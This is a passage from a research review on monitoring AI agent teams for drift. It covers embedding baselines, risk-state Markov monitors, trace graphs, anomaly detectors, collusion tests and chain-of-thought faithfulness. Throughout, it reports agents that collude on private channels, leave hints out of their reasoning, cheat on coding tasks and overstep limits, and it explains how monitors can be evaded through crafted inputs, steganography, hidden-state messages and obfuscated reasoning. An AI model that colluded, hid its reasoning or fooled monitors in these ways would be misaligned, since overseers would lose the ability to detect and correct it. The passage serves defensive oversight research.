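A monitor can compare an agent's reasoning with earlier reasoning that people have approved, instead of with a written instruction. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose this for financial institutions. They are concerned that an agent could keep approving the same share of credit applications but start doing so for different reasons, which a check on its decisions alone would miss.

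The monitor embeds the whole chain of thought from each approved run and averages the embeddings to get the agent's "golden path". For the riskiest agents, the average must include at least 500 runs that cover the agent's range of tasks, including edge cases, and people must have marked the reasoning in at least 10% of those runs as acceptable. Once the agent is in use, the monitor averages the embeddings of its most recent runs (100 in the simulations) and calculates the distance between that average and the golden path.

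Two averages of approved runs will also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the monitor repeatedly draws two random samples from the approved runs, one the size of the golden path's sample and one the size of the recent window, and records the distance between their averages. For the riskiest agents, it sets the limit so that only 5% of these distances exceed it. When Narayanan and Nagaraj split the approved runs into two equal halves instead of matching these sample sizes, the limit was so low that the monitor flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents even though they had not changed.

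If the distance exceeds the limit, a person reviews a sample of the agent's recent reasoning. If the distance exceeds 1.5 times the limit, or an earlier flag stays unresolved too long, the system takes the agent out of service along with every agent that depends on it. The agent is also suspended when there is a new version of its underlying model, until the company builds a new golden path.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the statistics in a simulation with 17 imaginary agents and no language model. Randomly generated lists of 128 numbers stood in for the embeddings of reasoning. They shifted the lists for seven agents by a large amount, and the monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. This shows that the calculation can detect a large shift in embeddings. The central idea, that the embeddings of an agent's real reasoning shift when its purpose shifts, remains untested, and Frias's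 results give reason to doubt it.

The method also detects change across many runs, not within one. If the coordinator drifts only in its March run, that run makes up one hundredth of the recent average and will barely move it. Another problem is that there is usually more than one proper way to do a job. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) argues that a monitor should compare a run with a set of valid ones, since agents may read files in a different order or divide the work differently. If half of the approved runs start from the invoices and half from the purchase orders, their average may resemble neither kind. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal and records events instead of wording, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

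Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge several other limits. For example, stated reasoning may not reflect what produced a decision, and someone who knows the golden path could craft inputs that change what the agent does while keeping the distance small.

### SafetyDrift

A monitor can avoid the problems of wording by tracking only what the agent has done. But counting events can miss a change in their severity. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised messages stayed flat while the messages became more serious. Instead of counting events, *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ranks the situations an agent can be in by risk and estimates how likely each one is to lead to a violation.

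The SafetyDrift system records three things after every step: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). For example, an agent that has read credentials is at the elevated level. If it then makes an irreversible network request, the level rises to violated and can never go back down.

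SafetyDrift then treats the run as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from recorded runs. An agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore about

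0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) = 0.24

The probability within five steps is 46%. The monitor looks up this probability before each action and intervenes if it is too high. Fixed rules classify about 85% of steps, so most steps don't need a language model.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, which produced 357 traces. They estimated the chances from 285 of these, separately for four categories of task, and tested the monitor on the other 72. It flagged 94.7% of the runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and 11.8% of the runs without. With so few test runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%, and the false positive rate from 5% to 27%. A judge model that looked at each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations, with a false positive rate of 38.2%.

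These results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the 157 runs in the two technical categories did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it started would have caught 97% of the violations in the full data set, with a false positive rate of 12%, which is almost exactly how well SafetyDrift did on its test runs. The published results therefore don't show that tracking the agent's risk level adds much to knowing its type of task, although tracking does delay the alarm until the agent has done something risky.

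The comparison with the judge model also favours SafetyDrift, because much the same rules that the monitor uses determined which runs counted as violations. These rules are based on which tools the agent used, not what it did with them. An agent that reads customer data and then emails a properly anonymised summary would count as committing a violation. In the invoice example, the reporting agent might read suppliers' bank details while checking a mismatch. Its email to the manager would then count as a data leak, even though the report is what the manager asked for.

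Dhodapkar and Pishori use "safety drift" for a series of individually harmless actions that add up to a violation. Their model does not include the approved purpose, so it estimates how close an agent is to certain kinds of harm, whether or not the agent's aim has changed. It could still provide a warning before a sensitive action, and a judge model could then check what the manager had approved.

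### A graph of a programming agent's trace

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, published in August 2026, describes LivePlan, a monitor that looks for patterns in how an agent works. It turns the trace into a graph where each action or thought is a point and arrows connect the points in the order they occurred. If the agent repeats an earlier action, an arrow leads back to the existing point. LivePlan also labels each step with a phase of the work: finding the relevant code, reproducing the fault, changing the code or testing the change.

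LivePlan then uses fixed algorithms to search for ten kinds of drift. Repeating a loop several times means the agent is stuck. More than seven consecutive steps in the same phase suggest that it has stalled, and a missing phase means it has departed from its plan, for example by submitting a change without testing it. LivePlan runs these checks after the agent chooses an action but before the software carries it out. It blocks the action if the agent is looping or skipping a phase. For milder signs of drift, it allows the action and adds advice to the agent's prompt.

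A second, stronger model can write this advice, but LivePlan calls it only after the algorithms have found a problem, and not more than once every five steps. The researchers argue that a model asked both to find faults and to suggest corrections tends to find faults that aren't there. To test this, they compared LivePlan with a version that had no fixed algorithms and asked the same adviser to assess the run every five steps. The table gives the share of problems solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software faults:

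| Model running the agent | No monitor | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, LivePlan raised the share of solved problems by 5 to 11 percentage points. The algorithms took only a few milliseconds per problem, and the adviser cost between one and six cents. Across the three models on SWE-bench Pro, agents using LivePlan failed to solve 11 problems that they had solved without a monitor, compared with 44 when the adviser stepped in every five steps.

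Part of the improvement may be luck, because an agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The researchers repeated the runs without a monitor and kept only the problems with the same outcome both times. LivePlan still performed better on these, but its gains on SWE-bench Pro shrank from 5–15 percentage points to 3–10.

The tests measured how many problems the agents solved, not how accurately LivePlan detected drift. At least one of its ten signs of drift appeared in 86% of the unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% of those on SWE-bench Verified, including many successful runs. The seven-step limit is also rough, because the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. False alarms matter little when they lead only to advice, but a company could not ask a person to review every run that LivePlan flagged.

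LivePlan defines drift as a departure from how programming agents are expected to work, which is broader than a change of aim in some ways and narrower in others. Similar rules might flag the matching agent's fiftieth attempt to obtain a delivery note, when getting the note has begun to replace the agent's original aim. But the subagent that paid $2,300 did so in one call. If it didn't repeat itself or skip a phase, its graph would look like that of an agent doing its job well.

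## How are messages between agents monitored?

SafetyDrift and LivePlan each follow one agent's actions, so neither would detect drift that develops through messages between agents. Suppose the matching agent tells the coordinator that an invoice is $640 over its order and that last year's discount may explain it. The coordinator asks the reporting agent to put unexplained mismatches on the first page and the rest in an appendix. The reporting agent, short of space, summarizes the appendix as "minor timing and discount differences". A sensible colleague might write any of these messages, and no agent has paid anything or edited a record. But the manager asked for every mismatch above $500, and the report doesn't list this one.

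Comparing each message with the manager's text works when a single message changes the instruction, as when "never pay" was softened to "pay if needed". Here, the matching agent reported the $640 mismatch, the coordinator kept it, and the reporting agent dropped it when shortening a list. To find the fault, a monitor has to follow the $640 from the matching agent's message to the report.

### Agents as nodes, messages as edges

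Researchers usually represent a team of agents as a graph. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a paper on stopping harmful messages from spreading, defines each agent as a node and each channel as a directed edge, so the channel from the coordinator to the matching agent is separate from the channel back. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also makes each tool a node and each tool call an edge. Its edges store the time, the content of the message or call, the response and any recorded reasoning.

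He and colleagues draw this graph twice. The version they draw before the agents start shows every interaction the design allows, and the version they build during the run shows what actually happened. A monitor can then check the graph at three levels:

| Level | What the monitor asks | Example from the March invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Is this agent or tool acting within its role? | The reporting agent calls the payment function |
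| Edge | Does this message change the task without authorisation? | The coordinator tells the matching agent to "resolve" mismatches |
| Path | Do several acceptable steps add up to something improper? | A $640 mismatch passes through three agents and drops out of the report |

### SentinelAgent

The monitor that He and colleagues built collects events from a running team of agents through standard logging software. It combines these events with the agents' current permissions, memory contents and any earlier violations. It doesn't need access to the models' internals, so a company could use it with rented agents.

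Before the first run, a language model reads each agent's role and tools and drafts a list of normal and abnormal behaviour, which security experts then correct. SentinelAgent also keeps a library of paths known to be dangerous, because treating every unexpected path as an attack would raise too many false alarms.

SentinelAgent uses several checks rather than a single anomaly score. During a run, an IBM model checks the nodes for attempts to override an agent's instructions and for invented tool calls. LlamaFirewall, the set of safeguards that includes AlignmentCheck, checks the messages (the edges). The monitor also compares the path so far with those in its library. If the path matches a dangerous one, the monitor repeats the node and edge checks along it with a lower threshold. If these checks find a fault, the monitor reports where the harmful input entered, which agents it passed through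 and what weakness it exploited at each. If they find nothing, a person reviews the path.

He et al. tried this on an email assistant made up of three agents. In one test, an email contained a malicious link and a request to forward the email to another address. One agent classified it as suitable for an automatic reply, and another forwarded it. In a second test, a stranger asked what the user was doing. The replying agent was allowed to check the calendar only for whether the user was free, but it replied that the user was busy with his wife's dinner. Both attacks followed paths that also occur in proper runs, so the monitor had to check the content of each step as well as the order of the steps.

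SentinelAgent detected both attacks, as well as a third on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. But He and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates, and the attacks followed paths already in the library. Each attack also began with a planted instruction, whereas nobody planted one in the case of the missing $640. An expert would have had to foresee that path to add it to the library.

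### LumiMAS

*LumiMAS* learns what normal runs look like, so it doesn't need a library. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, every call to a language model, and every use of a tool. It extracts measures such as running time and token count from these events, and turns the text of each model output into an embedding.

An autoencoder then processes the run in order. This is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. Since it has learned only from proper runs, it rebuilds those fairly well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the error in the rebuilt version:

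score = average of (original value − rebuilt value)²

If the reporting agent normally lists mismatches in a minute but this time takes five and discusses supplier discounts, the score should rise. LumiMAS has one autoencoder for the execution measures, another for the embeddings, and a combined detector that uses what both have learned.

The researchers recorded more than 2,000 proper runs of each application and tested the detectors on seven kinds of failure. Half of the test runs were proper. They compared LumiMAS with a judge model, GPT-4o:

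| Failure | Combined detector: recall | False positive rate | Judge model: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Harmful instructions in the user's prompt (three kinds) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Harmful instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
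| Average over the seven tests | 77% | 27% | 81% | 40% |

The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model approach took more than eight seconds. But the combined detector's accuracy varied greatly. When the agents' memory contained false information, it flagged proper runs slightly more often than faulty ones. The text-only detector did better on that test: it caught 71% of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 28% of proper ones.

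LumiMAS initially flags an average of 27% of proper runs as faulty. To avoid interrupting these runs, it sends every flagged run to a language model that classifies the failure or dismisses the alarm. This step cut the false positive rate by about 60%. A second language model then reads the log in order and identifies the agent that first introduced the fault. This worked well for attacks, but a judge model did slightly better on invented facts and bias, which originate inside an agent's language model.

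The model that classifies failures often mislabeled attacks as invented facts. The researchers suggest that manipulation can look like an ordinary reasoning error in which the agent drifts from its task. The monitor still raises an alarm, but the company may try the wrong fix, such as rewording the coordinator's instructions instead of looking for a planted document.

None of the seven tests involved a gradual change of aim. Like MI9, LumiMAS can miss drift that was already present in the runs it learned from. Its text score relies on embeddings, and Frias found that these can change very little when one word reverses an instruction. A company also has to retrain the detector when it replaces one of its agents' tools.

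### Newer detectors

*SAIGuard* (2026) describes an earlier system, G-Safeguard, that learns to recognise harmful agents from the graph of messages between agents and then isolates them. In the invoice team, isolating the coordinator would stop the whole job. *PropGuard* (2026) has a language model start with suspicious agents and trace their influence, both between agents and across rounds within the same agent. It also checks whether anything has added text to an agent's memory. PropGuard instructs the model to treat missing a compromised agent as worse than flagging a sound one.

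Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, argue that most such defences assume that harmful messages look harmful and that agents act in rounds. In practice, agents often send messages at different times. Their detector examines activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Against stealthy attacks on agents that did act in rounds, it beat graph-based detectors by 0.22 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases caught with the share of alarms that are real.

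*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solved puzzles in simulated escape rooms. Each step had a known correct result, so software could label all 17,180 actions, about 20% of which were wrong. The detectors depended heavily on labelled examples of faults, which a company would not have if it had never caught its agents drifting. Errors at the point where a fault began were among the hardest to detect, which suggests that tracing a fault to its source remains difficult.

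Early errors often surfaced much later. With most models, misreading a clue tended to lead to a wrong update at the end of the puzzle. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of errors occurred in puzzles that the team still solved, and mistakes in planning the order of the puzzles never caused the team to fail the current one. A monitor that works backwards from bad results would miss these errors. They were mistakes rather than changes of aim, but the monitor would just as easily overlook an agent that drifts while its team still delivers the report.

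### Comparing what agents say with what they do

Agents that share a job are supposed to coordinate, so a monitor needs a way to distinguish teamwork from collusion, in which some of the agents work together towards a goal of their own. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, address it by giving the team a shared objective that software can score, then comparing the agents' messages with their actions.

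In one of their tasks, agents representing software engineers discuss who should take which ticket, and then each chooses one. The team gains points for finishing tickets, especially important ones, and loses points for effort and for choosing the same ticket twice. Colosseum calculates each agent's regret, meaning how much better it could have done:

regret = best reward available to the agent, given the others' choices − reward it received

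If two agents may be colluding, their advantage over the rest is

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

Suppose four agents divide up batches of invoices. Agents A and B agree in private to take easy batches, then tell C and D that the best remaining ones are already taken. The scores might be:

| Agent | Reward received | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
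| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 13 | 4 |

A and B have an average regret of 0.5, and C and D have an average of 3.5, so A and B have an advantage of 3. The team received 34 points. If the better choices don't clash, it could have received 42, so its overall regret is 8.

The pair might also have an advantage because they chose first or were better suited to the work. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ran each task with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, and did not tell any agent to collude. A judge model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

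Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable change in what the agents did. Advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but it would rise in about half of them by chance if the channel had no effect.

Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then choose ordinary actions. Agents running on Kimi K2 did this even when they were told to maximise their pair's reward. Letting them choose first barely helped, so they were failing to take better options that were still available.

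But some of the talk in the first experiment may not have been collusion. In one published message, an agent claims a task, suggests others for its partner and adds "Let's avoid duplicates". The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

The reverse case, an advantage without suspicious talk, is harder for a message monitor to catch. In 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1-mini, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 but the judge's rating by only 0.13. The researchers call this result exploratory because they chose the model after it showed a large effect in the first test, and because the confidence interval for its advantage barely excluded zero. When agents did have instructions to favour their pair, advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's rating rose by at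 least one point in the same number.

An agent's role also affected what collusion could achieve. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reached their goals more reliably than those made up of ordinary departments. The coordinator has a similar position in the invoice team, because every other agent works from its messages. If the company can check only some messages closely, it should start with the coordinator's.

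Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported any collusion it found to the whole team. This reduced the pair's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. However, all the pairs in this test had instructions to collude, and the monitor flagged any private agreement about who would take which task, so it might also flag a lot of harmless planning.

In a meeting-scheduling task, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away all week. Giving every agent access to the colleague's real calendar reduced the number that accepted the claim from 8 in 40 to none. The invoice agents could likewise look up a supplier's discount in the accounting system before accepting another agent's claim about it.

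Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible result, which a company won't know for its real March invoices. The company could instead run the same agents on test accounts with 20 planted mismatches. If the final report contains only 17 of them, the company can see that three are missing, however reasonable the agents' messages sound. Idowu and colleagues point out that attributing coordination to a particular agent can still be very difficult.

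### Messages that a text monitor can't interpret

Reading the private channel worked because the agents wrote to each other in plain English. Agents that exchange many messages may instead develop shorthand, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. For example, "Treat 4471 like 4402" is clear only to a reader who knows that an earlier message moved supplier 4402's mismatch to the appendix. A monitor needs the earlier conversation to interpret such shorthand. Alternatively, the company can require agents to write out amounts and decisions in full.

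Coded text is harder to detect because it looks like normal language. In steganography, the sender and receiver share a convention that gives some feature of an ordinary message a second meaning. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language models exchanged secrets this way without the overseer detecting them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) warns that such codes could defeat transcript monitoring even in channels the designer intended the agents to use. It proposes examining several agents' activations together, in addition to reading their messages.

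Agents may also coordinate without sending messages. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Only a check on results, such as Colosseum's, could reveal such coordination.

Agents could also exchange numbers instead of words. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. One agent can send its hidden states directly to another, which processes them as if they were part of its prompt. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which this method used 50% to 80% fewer tokens than text and ran three to seven times faster. Developers could therefore adopt it just to save money, but a judge model would then have no text to read.

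### Beyond the Transcript

Kaur and colleagues built a monitor for exchanges between agents. It links each hidden state to the action the receiving agent takes next. They trained it only on ordinary exchanges, so it doesn't need examples of every possible attack.

The monitor first measures how unusual the hidden states are. For each number x, it takes the average μ and the standard deviation σ from ordinary exchanges in the same context, then calculates

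unusualness = average of ((x − μ) / σ)²

The monitor then measures a message's influence by comparing the receiver's likely choices with and without it. In the simulated auction, collusion means keeping bids low. If the receiver would bid 50 credits on average without the message and 42 with it, the message has lowered the expected bid by 8. The monitor adds a term for any other change in the probabilities of the bids.

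Finally, an autoencoder detects internal features that rarely appear in ordinary exchanges, which can help explain an alarm. The monitor applies these checks in order, so a strange message ranks higher if it affects the receiver.

The researchers tested pairs of agents running on four small open-weight models. Their main measure was AUROC, here the probability that the monitor scores a collusive exchange above a proper one. It averaged 0.993 when both agents used models from the same family. When the models came from different families, the monitor had to translate between their hidden states, and the average fell to 0.854, meaning it scored the proper exchange higher in about one in seven comparisons. A company would also need to know the false positive rate at a particular threshold, which AUROC doesn't give.

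These averages count collusion in ordinary text as well as in hidden states, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects hidden states alone. The researchers also planted the attack, using a fixed list of numbers they had optimised in advance to produce low bids. They told the receiver to expect a private message and infer its strategic intent. The test doesn't show whether agents would develop such a code themselves, or whether the monitor would catch a subtler one.

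The monitor also needs access to the hidden states of both agents and the probabilities that the receiver assigns to each possible action. It needs a matching run of the same decision in which the message is missing or harmless. Only someone who runs the models, such as their developer or a company that hosts open-weight models itself, can provide all this.

The matching run is particularly important. In a separate test with up to 100 bidders, which counted only collusion through hidden states, the influence check alone had an AUROC of 1.000 in every setting. The check for unusual numbers scored between 0.500 (chance) and 0.667. For a single bid, the host can rerun the decision with little compute. A matching run would be much harder to construct for an agent that has worked on invoices for an hour, because it has made hundreds of decisions that depend on one another.

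With full access, the host can also replace a suspicious message with a harmless one. Replacing messages reduced the share of low bids by 47 percentage points, compared with 2 points when the host only added instructions to the colluding agents' prompts. A simpler option for the company with the invoices is to let its agents exchange only written messages.

### Listing every channel

A monitor can check only known channels. The auction with 100 bidders had 9,900 possible sender and receiver pairs, counting each direction separately. Kaur and colleagues' monitor had to inspect at most 20 exchanges because the researchers had scheduled which bidders would collude. A monitor in real use would have no such schedule.

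To make its own list of channels, the company can note which agents can write to each part of the system and which can read from it. Any part that one agent can write to and another can read is a channel. For the invoice team, the channels include supplier records, the shared folder, and even the names of the files in that folder. The matching agent's comment about the delivery note, which divided the two reviewers, was also a message to any agent that opened the record later.

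Agents can coordinate through an ordinary shared resource, and Nakamura and colleagues cite the message board in the Hugging Face incident as an example. A graph of only direct messages would not show such an exchange. In a graph of Magentic-One, He and colleagues include the team's shared task record as a node. Writing to the record creates one edge and reading from it creates another, so the monitor can follow information between agents that never address each other.

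Shared storage can also delay a message's effect. He et al. warn that a false entry may look harmless when an agent writes it and affect a decision several rounds later. A comment from the March run could influence the agents that check the April invoices, so the monitor has to record who wrote the comment and when. Logs that agents can read can carry messages in the same way, since an agent can choose the wording of a logged search query or error report.

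The company can shorten the list by removing access that the agents don't need. The reporting agent has to see the mismatches but not the comments in supplier records, and none of the three agents needs to read the monitor's log.

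## Does the stated reasoning show what the agent will do?

A monitor that reads reasoning or messages can detect drift only if the text reflects what the agent is doing. Reasoning is faithful if it describes what produced the agent's behaviour, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict something about that behaviour, such as whether the agent is about to break one of the manager's rules. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

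Suppose the coordinator tells the matching agent that the March accounts should close without open items. The matching agent finds an invoice that is $640 over an $8,000 order. It writes, "The difference is exactly 8%. With an 8% surcharge in the supplier's record, the two would match", and requests a tool call to add the surcharge. The reasoning leaves out the coordinator's remark, so it doesn't faithfully explain why the agent tried to make the invoice match. But a judge that has been told about the manager's ban on editing records can still flag it.

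Even when an agent truthfully writes, "I'm opening record 4471 because the coordinator asked me to," a monitor can't tell from that statement what the coordinator wants with the record.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know the real cause of an answer, so they usually plant one. Chen and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends their study. Chen's team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or code that appears to mark A as correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

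"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an explanation that looks thorough may still omit the cause of the answer.

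Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Among these, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints that reported someone's opinion were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. An agent that receives many emails from unhappy stakeholders is under much the same kind of influence.

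These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the opinion hints, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that checks only the agent's messages to the user would miss much of what its reasoning reveals.

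Some of the apparent omissions may also be lucky guesses. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's method. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of science questions twice, both times without a hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint, the test would have attributed those 16 answers to the hint and marked the model down for not mentioning it. Anthropic later corrected for guesses spread evenly over all the options, but METR points out that a model may rule out one or two options before guessing.

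*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions without planted hints, and found models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. These models must have produced at least one of the two arguments to fit the answer.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

A monitor needs only enough evidence to raise an alarm, not a full account of the cause. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments on cheating in coding tasks, Baker and colleagues found that reading the reasoning worked much better than reading the actions alone. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, who are sceptical of such monitoring in general, describe the detection as highly reliable in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026).

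Monitors can catch far more harmful behavior by reading an agent's reasoning than by reading only its actions. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), agents pursued a harmful side task alongside their assigned one. When nobody told the agents to hide their reasoning, monitors that read only the reasoning caught about 96% to 98% of the cases, compared with 8% to 20% for monitors that read only the actions.

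Anthropic's tests of auto mode seem to show the opposite, since its classifier missed more overstepping when it could read the agent's prose and tool results. The results may differ because the agents misbehaved for different reasons. An agent with a harmful side task has to plan it, and the plan is evidence of the misbehavior. The agents in Anthropic's cases were mostly trying to finish the user's job, and their prose could make the overstepping look justified to the classifier. Drift without an attacker is usually more like Anthropic's cases, so the 96% to 98% is probably too high for it.

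### Tasks that require written reasoning

The hints in Anthropic's test were also very easy to use. METR reproduced three of them and found that every model it tested could understand them without writing anything down. A model that can use a hint without written reasoning has little need to mention it.

Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when models do need to reason. METR (2025) describes one of their experiments, in which a model had to solve a hard science question while making its reasoning appear to be about a different subject. A monitor looked for signs of the real subject. The two Gemini models tested failed to evade the monitor on their own, and METR found that Claude and GPT models struggled too.

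In its own experiment, METR varied how much reasoning a clue required. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which a model is very unlikely to guess, and removed any problem the model solved in ten attempts without help. METR then wrote 131 clues. Some gave the answer directly, and others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. METR also asked each model to solve only the clue and reply immediately, and counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

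METR also used two standards of faithfulness: a strict one, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers. It meets the relaxed standard because it shows the whole calculation, so a reader can see that the calculation has nothing to do with the problem the model was supposed to solve.

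METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Models were still unreliable under the strict standard, even on complex clues.

In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 judged whether a model had used a clue. It saw the mathematics problem and the model's reasoning and output, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It still detected about 99% when the clue was easy enough to use without reasoning. A right answer to a problem the model has been failing to solve looks odd, whatever explanation the model gives.

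These figures come from favourable conditions. METR's prompts pressed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more. The runs without clues also involved easier problems, so o3 may have told the two groups apart partly by difficulty. A false positive rate of 3.8% is also high for detecting rare drift.

METR expects monitoring to work for behaviour that takes planning and to fail for behaviour that doesn't, such as letting a job applicant's ethnicity affect the assessment of a CV. It suggests making bad behaviour take more thought. The company with the invoices could require an agent to enter the order number, the reason and the manager's approval before changing any supplier's record. An agent without approval would then have to make up an approval, and would probably have to reason about what to write.

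### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

To compare models, researchers need a score that doesn't depend on a single type of hint. Guan and colleagues proposed one in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes how its tests work. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer, and has to predict something about the agent's behaviour. There are three types of test:

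| Type of test | What the monitor has to determine | Example from the March invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Did something the researchers added to the prompt influence the response? | Did the coordinator's remark about closing the accounts affect what the agent reported? |
| Process | Did the agent take a particular step in solving the task? | Did it check the delivery note? |
| Outcome | Does the response have a particular property? | Does the report leave out a mismatch? |

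For outcome tests, the score is the geometric mean of two success rates:

score = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%, so it scores 0. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.94. The score doesn't account for how rare the behaviour is, so most of the alarms from a monitor that scores 0.94 can still be false.

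Intervention tests are harder to score, because some responses would have been the same without the intervention. Bürger and colleagues set out the calculation. Imagine that the matching agent leaves a mismatch out of its findings in 20 of 100 runs. When the coordinator adds the remark about closing the accounts, it does so in 80 of 100. The remark must then account for at least

(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75

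of the omissions in the second group. If the agent's reasoning acknowledges the remark's influence in only 24 of those 80 runs, or 30%, then

recall = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

with a maximum of 1. Guan and colleagues combine this figure with a measure of false alarms, whereas Bürger and colleagues use it alone. They argue that a run without any visible effect can't usually serve as proof that the remark had no influence.

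The calculation can't identify which of the 80 omissions the remark caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model's score could therefore rise without the monitor getting any better at detecting the responses the intervention caused. For example, the agent might begin to mention the remark in runs where it would have left out the mismatch anyway.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Chen found that reasoning was longer when it omitted a hint, which seems to conflict with this, but the two groups measured different things. A model can argue at length for an answer it took from a hint without mentioning it, and longer reasoning may still give a monitor more evidence on a harder task.

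The monitor's ability also mattered. A weak monitor did better when Guan and colleagues gave it more time to reason, and the extra time helped more if it could read the agent's chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also distinguishes between what an ideal monitor could learn from a piece of reasoning and what a limited one actually learns. A monitor can therefore score low even when the agent's reasoning contains everything it should have noticed, in which case the developer may need a better monitor.

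### Necessary reasoning with a missing cause

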